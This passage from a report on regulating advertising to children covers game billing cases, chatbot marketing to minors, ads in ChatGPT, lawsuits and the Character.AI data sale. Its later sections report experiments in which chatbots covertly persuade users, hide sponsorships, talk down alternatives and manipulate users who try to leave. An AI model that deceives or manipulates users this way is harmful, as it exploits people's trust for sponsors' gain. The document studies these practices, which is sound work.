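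The refunds took two years to arrive. In December 2024, the FTC sent out more than $72 million in over 629,000 payments (IBTimes UK's *Fortnite Refund Policy*), an average of about $114 each. A second round of about $126 million followed in June 2025. Unlike the app stores' refunds, this money came from a fund that Epic had paid in full, so Epic would not have kept the unclaimed money if few people had filed claims.

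### Loot boxes in Genshin Impact

Players can agree to a charge without knowing what they are buying. The fantasy game *Genshin Impact* sells loot boxes that may contain a rare character. In January 2025 its publisher, Cognosphere, settled FTC claims of deception, unfairness and COPPA violations. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about their chances of winning the rarest prizes and how much those prizes would cost.

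Players used dollars to buy one currency, exchanged it for a second, and exchanged that for the tokens that open a box, which made the cost hard to see. To work out the cost of one attempt, a player had to convert back through every exchange rate, and for the cost of a prize, she also had to account for the odds. The FTC said that some players spent hundreds of dollars on prizes they had little chance of winning.

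Cognosphere must now disclose the odds and the exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to anyone under 16. The consent requirement goes further than COPPA, which covers children only through age 12, though a 15-year-old may well understand odds better than some adults do. The company also paid a $20 million civil penalty, but families who had already spent money on the boxes received nothing from the settlement.

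### Why these cases succeeded where the 1978 proposal failed

Congress's 1980 restriction covers only rules, so it did not prevent the FTC from suing companies over their billing. Suing one company at a time also avoided the broad alliance that had formed against the 1978 proposal. Farmers had no stake in the FTC's case against Amazon, and Apple had already settled. The FTC needed only evidence of how one company's billing worked, not a definition of children's programming.

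The injury from in-app purchases was lost money, which a court can total from card statements. In 1978, FTC staff had to show that commercials led children to eat more sugar and that the sugar decayed their teeth, and they could not establish the first link. With an in-app purchase, the charge itself is the harm, so there is no similar chain of causes to prove. Small charges count too, because many small losses can add up to a substantial injury.

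The app cases also depended on consent. The 1978 proposal had relied on what young children could understand, but that hardly mattered in the app cases because the card belonged to a parent who had not agreed to the charges. The same reasoning protected adults whom *Fortnite*'s buttons had confused. It also avoided most First Amendment problems, since an order about billing does not stop a company from advertising.

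Beales's argument about parents supports these cases, since no parent could control a hidden 15-minute window. But the theory no longer applies once a parent knowingly types the password. If Strawberry Shortcake praises the metal knife all afternoon and a worn-down father pays for it, he has consented. The theory also largely doesn't cover a 13-year-old who spends her own birthday money on costumes.

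### Advertising that looks like entertainment

Unlike purchases in games and apps, hidden advertising doesn't put an unexpected charge on anyone's card. In October 2022 the FTC held a workshop on what it calls blurred advertising, which is advertising mixed into entertainment such as influencer videos, toy unboxing clips, and sponsored worlds inside games. *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023) presents the FTC staff's conclusions.

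Whether a video counts as advertising depends on facts the viewer cannot see, such as whether the maker gave a celebrity the jumper she is praising. Traditional commercials are easier to spot because they have a beginning, an end and often a "skip" button. In research by the children's marketing company SuperAwesome, fewer than half of children aged 5 to 11 correctly identified an influencer's advertisement or an unboxing video, though more did so when the cues were clearer.

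The usual remedy is a label, but the staff gave several reasons to expect little from labels alone. Most children aged 3 to 5 cannot read one. Older children are watching the video or playing the game, and would miss some of the fun if they stopped to think about the sponsor. Many also feel that they know the influencer personally, and take a paid recommendation as a friend's advice. The number of advertisements is also a problem. By one estimate, some teenagers see 1,260 a day. If each took five seconds to recognise and resist, as a workshop speaker supposed, that would take an hour and three-quarters a day.

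The wording of a label affects whether children understand it. Google told the workshop that only one child in ten understood the phrase "includes paid promotion". It then tried "This channel got money or free things to make this video" in an animated explanation linked to an icon, and nine in ten could say what had happened and why. This is Google's account of its own research, and the children tested had watched the explanation, which few would do unprompted. Eva van Reijmersdal and Sophia van Dam, whom the staff cite, found that 12- to 14-year-olds recognised advertising better when the label added that the company paid "to make you like" the product. Recognising an advertisement does not guarantee resisting it, as Lin and colleagues found with the Heineken post.

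The staff's first recommendation is therefore that companies should not blur advertising at all. For those that do, they recommend:

- spoken and written disclosures at the moment the product appears, in words a child can follow
- a single icon that children can learn to recognise
- teaching children, parents and schools how digital advertising works
- platform rules that make creators declare paid content, with controls that let parents block it

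The staff's suggestion to separate advertising from entertainment with a blank screen or a spoken announcement has weak support, since similar separators on television mostly failed to help young children. Their suggestion to use a different host for the advertisement is better supported, given Kunkel's experiment with cartoon characters.

The paper is staff guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. The FTC could still sue over a particular video as deceptive, but it would have to find the video first. The staff note that an influencer with a small following may reach very few people and no regulators. Industry speakers at the workshop also warned that restrictions would mean fewer free videos for children, and the later losses on YouTube suggest that their concern was reasonable.

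Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act would legally require influencers to disclose advertising. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, each paid message would have to carry the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the brand would have to ensure that the influencer complied. Making brands share responsibility is valuable because a toy company is much easier to find than a thousand small channels. But a child who doesn't understand "includes paid promotion" is unlikely to understand "commercial collaboration" either.

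### Star Stable and the European cases

EU law prohibits directly urging children to buy, so European authorities can challenge the sales talk itself. They used this power against *Star Stable Online*, a Swedish horse-riding game. The game is free up to a certain level, after which players pay once or subscribe. They can also buy a virtual currency to spend on items. The Swedish consumers' association reported the game to the national regulator in March 2024 (Sveriges Konsumenter, *Anmälan*, 2024).

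A year later the EU's network of national consumer authorities found four breaches, according to *National consumer authorities and Commission take action on harmful practices*, from Norway's consumer regulator, Forbrukertilsynet. The game's advertisements urged children to buy or to persuade adults to buy for them. Time-limited offers put pressure on players, information about the currency was unclear, and the company had not ensured that its influencers disclosed advertising. The authorities gave the company a month to propose changes. They did not have to show that any parent had lost money, but they did not order refunds.

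At the same time, the network published general principles on game currencies, which asked companies to show prices in real money and not to force players to buy surplus coins. If a hat costs 450 coins and the smallest bundle holds 500, the player must buy 50 she did not want, and the leftover coins give her a reason to buy again. The principles were not binding, and in September 2026 the network concluded that "a high number of video game companies" had made no substantive changes (Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog targeting King, Supercell, Mojang* (2026)). It opened action involving nine companies, including the makers of *Minecraft* and *Candy Crush Saga*, and separately pursued Activision Blizzard over issues including direct marketing to children (The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026)).

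The industry's trade bodies dispute the legal basis for the principles. They offered to make prices clearer and refund unauthorised purchases by minors, but only if the authorities first settle that dispute. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would settle part of it by law. It would apply the FTC's idea of consent before any purchase, by requiring games aimed at minors, or known to attract them, to keep paid currencies switched off for minors until a parent approves.

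## How AI products are promoted to minors

AI companies are promoting chatbots to minors, many of whom already use them. In a Common Sense Media survey from July 2025, 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once, and one in three used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. A JAMA Network study from February 2026 found that 20% of preteens and 9% of 8- and 9-year-olds used chatbots. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) gives both figures. The Youth AI Safety Institute's figure for 9- to 12-year-olds was much higher, nearly half, probably because it counted every child who had ever tried a chatbot or companion.

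*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Both figures could be true even if a minority of teenagers used ChatGPT very heavily. If nine teenagers spend 5 minutes a day on it and a tenth spends 100, the average is 14.5 minutes. The nine in ten also include a teenager who asks for algebra help once a week and talks to ChatGPT about other things the rest of the time.

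### Teenage versions, family accounts, characters and toys

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company automatically moves users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers don't have to choose it, so the marketing can address the adults around them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) uses the slogan "Built for learning, backed by protections". It describes a study mode that guides pupils through a problem, and settings that let parents choose when that mode is on. It also includes praise for the homework reminders from a maths teacher in Miami, and stories of teenagers who used AI to build a search-and-rescue system and audio games for blind pupils.

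OpenAI also promotes its products through schools. It offers a separate ChatGPT for Teachers and has announced a partnership with the education organisation CodeAI to give pupils and teachers tools for learning how AI works. Some of this is educational, since the stated aims include teaching pupils to question AI and catch its mistakes. But it also introduces pupils to the company through people they trust, which would have been valuable to a cereal maker advertising to children. In *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Axios expected the launch to revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all.

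Google reached younger children through family accounts. In May 2025 it began telling parents who manage a child's account through its Family Link service that children under 13 would be able to use its chatbot, Gemini. Parents could turn off their child's access. This route suits COPPA's parental consent requirement well, because Google is already in contact with a parent.

Social media companies have put AI characters inside apps that teenagers already open every day, so they hardly need to advertise the characters. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including the makers of companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Nomi, about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) reports that, according to internal documents,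 Meta had allowed its assistants to flirt and act out romances with children, including eight-year-olds.

On Character.AI, the best-known companion app, users talk to characters made by other users. These have included celebrities and children's cartoon characters, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). American television rules stop a cartoon character from selling toys during its own show, but on Character.AI the product is the child's direct conversation with the character.

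Toys can bring the technology behind chatbots to children too young to use the chatbots themselves, such as those under ChatGPT's minimum age of 13. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025. That November, the consumer group US PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, and found that it would discuss sexual topics. OpenAI then suspended access for Kumma's maker.

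### How advertising inside a chatbot works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Labeled advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asks for recipe ideas might see one for a grocery delivery service (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertising system is separate from the chat model and advertisers cannot influence the answers. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT makes a picture.

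Advertisers pay either for each thousand views or for each click. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the system that chooses among them as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a simple version, the system multiplies each bid by a score for how well the advertisement fits the conversation. Suppose a man asks for a curry recipe. A grocery service bids $2 a click and scores 0.9 for relevance, while a cruise line bids $5 and scores 0.2. The grocery service wins by 1.8 to 1.0 and pays about $1.11 a click, the lowest bid that would match the cruise line.

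OpenAI judges an advertisement's relevance by the topic and intent of the conversation, the advertisement's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about suitable contexts. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements, which makes the advertising behavioural. With personalisation off, the advertising is contextual, but a chat reveals much more about the user than watching a video about ponies does, because the user may have explained over several messages what he can afford and why he is worried. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and says that it does not share conversations with advertisers.

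Other companies had made different choices by May 2026, when Qiu and Mei compared their published policies.

| Service | Commercial content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, chosen from the whole session and introduced by an "ad voice" |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and in some markets within the AI summary of search results |
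| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in chats, but chats may help choose advertisements on Meta's other apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings, which advertisers cannot pay to enter |
| Claude | None |

All the companies that ran advertisements labelled them and kept them apart from the AI's answers. Copilot's "ad voice" explains how the advertisement relates to what the user was discussing, which weakens that separation a little. Meta's approach avoids the problem of separating advertisements from answers, since a teenager could talk about make-up in one app and see an advertisement for lipstick in another.

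Qiu and Mei are more concerned about payments that could change the answer itself. They sort commercial influence into four levels. If the 13-year-old asks about her skin, a paid answer could name a particular face wash, or it could name no brand but present spots as a problem that needs products. It could also send her to a shop or, over many conversations, teach her to care more about her skin. A label works for the named face wash but much less well for the other three levels.

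Qiu and Mei define the influence of payment as the difference between the probability that a chatbot recommends a product with payment and the probability that it does so without. If a chatbot would recommend a face wash in 10 of 100 conversations without payment and in 30 with it, the influence is 20 percentage points. An outsider reading the chatbot's answers can see only the rate with payment. Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to affect the wording of an answer, but Qiu and Mei found no company that disclosed using one.

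### Which users see no advertisements

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that advertisements are "not currently shown to teens in any tier". This is a company policy that OpenAI could change. It applies to accounts that OpenAI has identified as belonging to someone under 18, based on the age on the account or, where available, age prediction.

Age prediction is a form of age assurance that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how the person uses it. The signals include the stated age, the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and the general topics they discuss. A 15-year-old who gives a false birthday but asks about homework every weekday at 4 p.m. will probably be placed in the teenage version, while one who mostly asks about football results late at night may be classed as an adult and see advertisements. OpenAI earns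 a little revenue from each minor it mistakes for an adult and loses some from each adult it mistakes for a minor, but the lawsuits it faces give it a strong reason to be careful.

People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI shows advertisements to these users too, and promises only that the advertisements are suitable for all audiences. Signals based on account history are missing for these users, so the 13-year-old with the skin problem could see an advertisement if she didn't sign in and asked about something other than her health.

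*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, Brookings Institution, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. The same researchers and Ro Encarnación ran an audit, described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, with 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They held more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. Lower-income accounts were more likely to get advertisements, whatever their race. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so a $50,000 gap would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

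This pattern does not show that OpenAI targets poorer users, since advertisers' own choices in an auction could also produce it. The audit varied income and race but not age, so it cannot show whether the rule for minors works. Testing that would require paired accounts like those in the TikTok audit, with one set behaving like 15-year-olds who had lied about their birthdays.

How often ChatGPT shows advertisements depends a good deal on the questions. The audit collected fewer than 3 advertisements per 100 conversations, but Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* reports a 500-question test on the mobile app in which about one question in five produced an advertisement. A minor whom OpenAI mistook for an adult might therefore see few advertisements or many.

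### Safety claims as advertising claims

When a company tells parents that a chatbot is safe for their children, it is advertising, and American law on deceptive advertising applies. Safety matters to a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental controls page and the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly while it knew of serious risks, including self-harm and violence.

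Florida will probably find the slogan harder to challenge, because a court may consider it too vague to be false. PPC Land quotes a more specific claim from OpenAI's LinkedIn advertisements, which assured parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" as well as parental controls. Florida can compare that claim with what ChatGPT did. Much will depend on whether a reasonable parent takes "always-on" to mean that the protections never fail, or only that nobody has to switch them on.

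Florida also alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI collected their information without parental consent. It alleges these COPPA violations under its own consumer protection law, which, unlike COPPA, lets the state collect penalties, up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. But the state would probably still have to meet COPPA's actual-knowledge test. According to PPC Land, Florida points out in its complaint that the free version did not verify ages at all. This suggests that OpenAI failed to find out users' ages, but evidence like YouTube's sales pitches to toy makers would make it easier to prove that it knew children were using ChatGPT.

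In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida is asking the court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out. The state also wants the court to declare the marketing of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which summarizes these requests and was published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supports the suit.

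Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want limits on self-improving AI.

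OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It also said that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its point about perfection is fair as a matter of engineering, but whether it is a defence to a deception claim depends on whether the advertisements had admitted that the protections were imperfect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens after Florida had sued, so its current protections are poor evidence of whether its earlier claims were true.

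The states have reason to think deception cases can bring large settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Deception cases also avoid the problem that ended the FTC's 1978 proceeding. A state needs to show only what a company claimed and what its product did, and does not have to decide which audiences are too young for advertising.

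The FTC has so far sought information about companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they ran them: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. It asked how they made money from users' engagement, how they tested for harm to children before and after release, what they told parents about the risks, and what they did with the contents of conversations. The FTC can demand this information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The question about engagement is the most useful for advertising policy, because a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to prolong them even if it never shows an advertisement.

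### Character.AI and the sale of its users' chats

States say that Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while knowing that they posed serious safety risks (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Parents sued the company over harm to their children. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

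The chatbots also made promises. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, cites a court filing by the states that describes two consumer groups testing a character that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A user could rely on that statement even if no employee wrote it. Character.AI's privacy policy said that the company did not sell personal information for money.

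Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and moved to sell its business (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that any sale would have to protect children and consumers. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set. In November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day. The bid covered the app, the AI models, users' chats and the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

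The number of attorneys general objecting then grew to 42. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The data included chats about users' most private troubles, linked to their profiles and internet addresses, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The states argued that bankruptcy did not release the company from privacy laws such as COPPA, and asked the court to keep all minors' chats out of any sale.

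The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company denied that it was selling to a data broker, and said that adults' chats were being transferred so that those users could keep using the service. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

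The exclusion is a gain for the states, and it evidently didn't deter the buyer, which more than tripled its offer. But it can protect only the accounts that Character.AI knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old, her chats will be transferred with the adults', just as ChatGPT may show her advertisements if it classifies her as an adult. The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones argues that the company may have built them from data it had no right to use, and that the court should establish how the company made them before allowing a sale. Removing a child's account does not remove what a model has already learned from her chats. Chopra made the same objection to letting Google keep what its recommendation system had learned from children on YouTube.

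## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

By May 2026 no major AI company had disclosed letting advertisers pay to change a chatbot's answers, but researchers have tested what could happen if one allowed this. They have also tested whether a chatbot can keep people talking after they say goodbye. The experiments that tried to change people's choices or opinions included only adults. The closest experiment with minors, on 11- to 15-year-olds, measured only how they felt about a chatbot's style of conversation.

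### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a participant unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

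| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

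The score is the average share of participants' guesses about promoted books that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 15% did when it hid its intent. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search page.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but how they described the other books seems to have mattered more. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly in a sentence or two. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. If the pattern holds for other products, a chatbot could steer the 13-year-old towards one face wash by mentioning that the others may dry out her skin.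 A child who has learned to distrust glowing praise would not find that suspicious.

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, about a seventh of the gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page. That difference could be due to chance, or the labels may have had a small effect. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, and they ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people.

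The stakes were low, since participants spent none of their own money. They could swap their book for $1, and more than 60% did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept their book was about the same in every group, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. It may equally show that few people cared much which book they got. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The study covered only one cheap product and one session.

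### Replies to a goodbye

The persuasive bookseller is a model of in-product advertising. Companion chatbots also practise in-product persuasion, most visibly when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six companion apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

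- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting that the user will miss something
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none, which shows that a companion app can avoid these tactics. The audit does not show that the companies wrote the replies deliberately. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and a model that has learned from fiction may produce a clingy character unprompted.

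The researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a kind farewell or one of five tactics. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or go on talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies, or a plain farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

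| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
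| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. This is probably partly because a kind farewell leaves nothing to answer, so any open-ended reply might have kept people for a while. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many said so politely, even when the chatbot had just claimed to be holding them by the arm.

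The tactics differed most in the resentment they caused. Pleading and restraint made people more inclined to quit, warn others and think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message kept people longest and had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than the plain farewell. Fear of losing customers therefore gives a company a reason to stop its chatbots from pleading, but not to remove the "one more thing" message.

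The gains were small, at most about 80 seconds per goodbye. Only 12% to 23% of chats in the conversation records that the researchers checked included a goodbye, though goodbyes were more common in long chats. In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" message was equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Participants in these experiments had talked to the chatbot for at most 15 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about users who have talked to the same character for months.

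### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The "Sponsored" labels had a weak effect, but a better disclosure might work. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that approach in late July with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies, and rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after.

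Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. It rose by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide that aim.

The notice about AI probably failed because people already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, even those who had seen no notice. The full disclosure made people more aware that somebody was trying to persuade them, and they argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

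This disclosure worked much better than the book labels, although both told people in advance that the chatbot would promote something. The label marked certain books but did not explain that the chatbot would also talk down the others, whereas the card showed people how the chatbot would try to persuade them. The tasks also differed, and people may guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of a free book.

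The result depends on a company publishing its real instructions, which a company with something to hide would be reluctant to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They chose policies on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade, and did not test whether the effect fades after people see the same card many times.

### Whether models favour sponsors

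The chatbots in the book experiment were instructed to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with a gentler instruction and no human customers. Each model acted as a travel assistant for a booking site that earned commission from certain airlines and encouraged the assistant to favour them. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

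When the customer had already chosen another airline, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. On average, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. They rarely gave false prices or flight times, so a check for false statements would have found little wrong with these sales pitches, even when they left out the sponsorship.

One test closely resembles a pupil's use of a chatbot. The researchers gave models a maths problem to solve and told them to promote the study services Chegg, Photomath and Brainly when the student needed them. All the models tried to solve the problem, which most could do easily. Most then also recommended a study service, though the GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick did not.

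Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. The researchers then added one sentence to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

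The drop is large, but the sentence that asked for a table also told the model to decide by price, and the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule worked nearly as well, at 2.4% for the downloadable models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser, which is probably closer to what an ordinary customer would think to say, left the rate at 20.1%. The method is also harder to apply to a face wash, where the cheapest is not obviously the best.

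When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same replies, the measured share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the classifier, but the effect of asking for a table barely changed. They did not test the table request in a harder case, in which a customer in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders. In that case, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

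### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that secretly steered its chatbot would want to do so in ordinary conversations, not in a single session about one subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

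The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a proposal of $1,500 a month. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from chance.

The covert version failed mainly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the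 unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

An earlier test in the same project suggests that the lack of openings mattered more than the secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to half of them. That half's attitudes to social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of participants who got a balanced account, and 0.10 more favourable three weeks later.

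Advertisers may find opportunities to persuade more easily than political campaigners do. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to read has already raised the subject, which helps explain why the concealed persuasion in the book experiment worked. The small effect of political persuasion is therefore weak evidence that covert advertising would fail.

### What carries over to children

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, come closest to testing these methods on minors. They showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each two short conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot speaks like a friend and promises to always be there. In the other, it gives similar advice but says that AI has no feelings.

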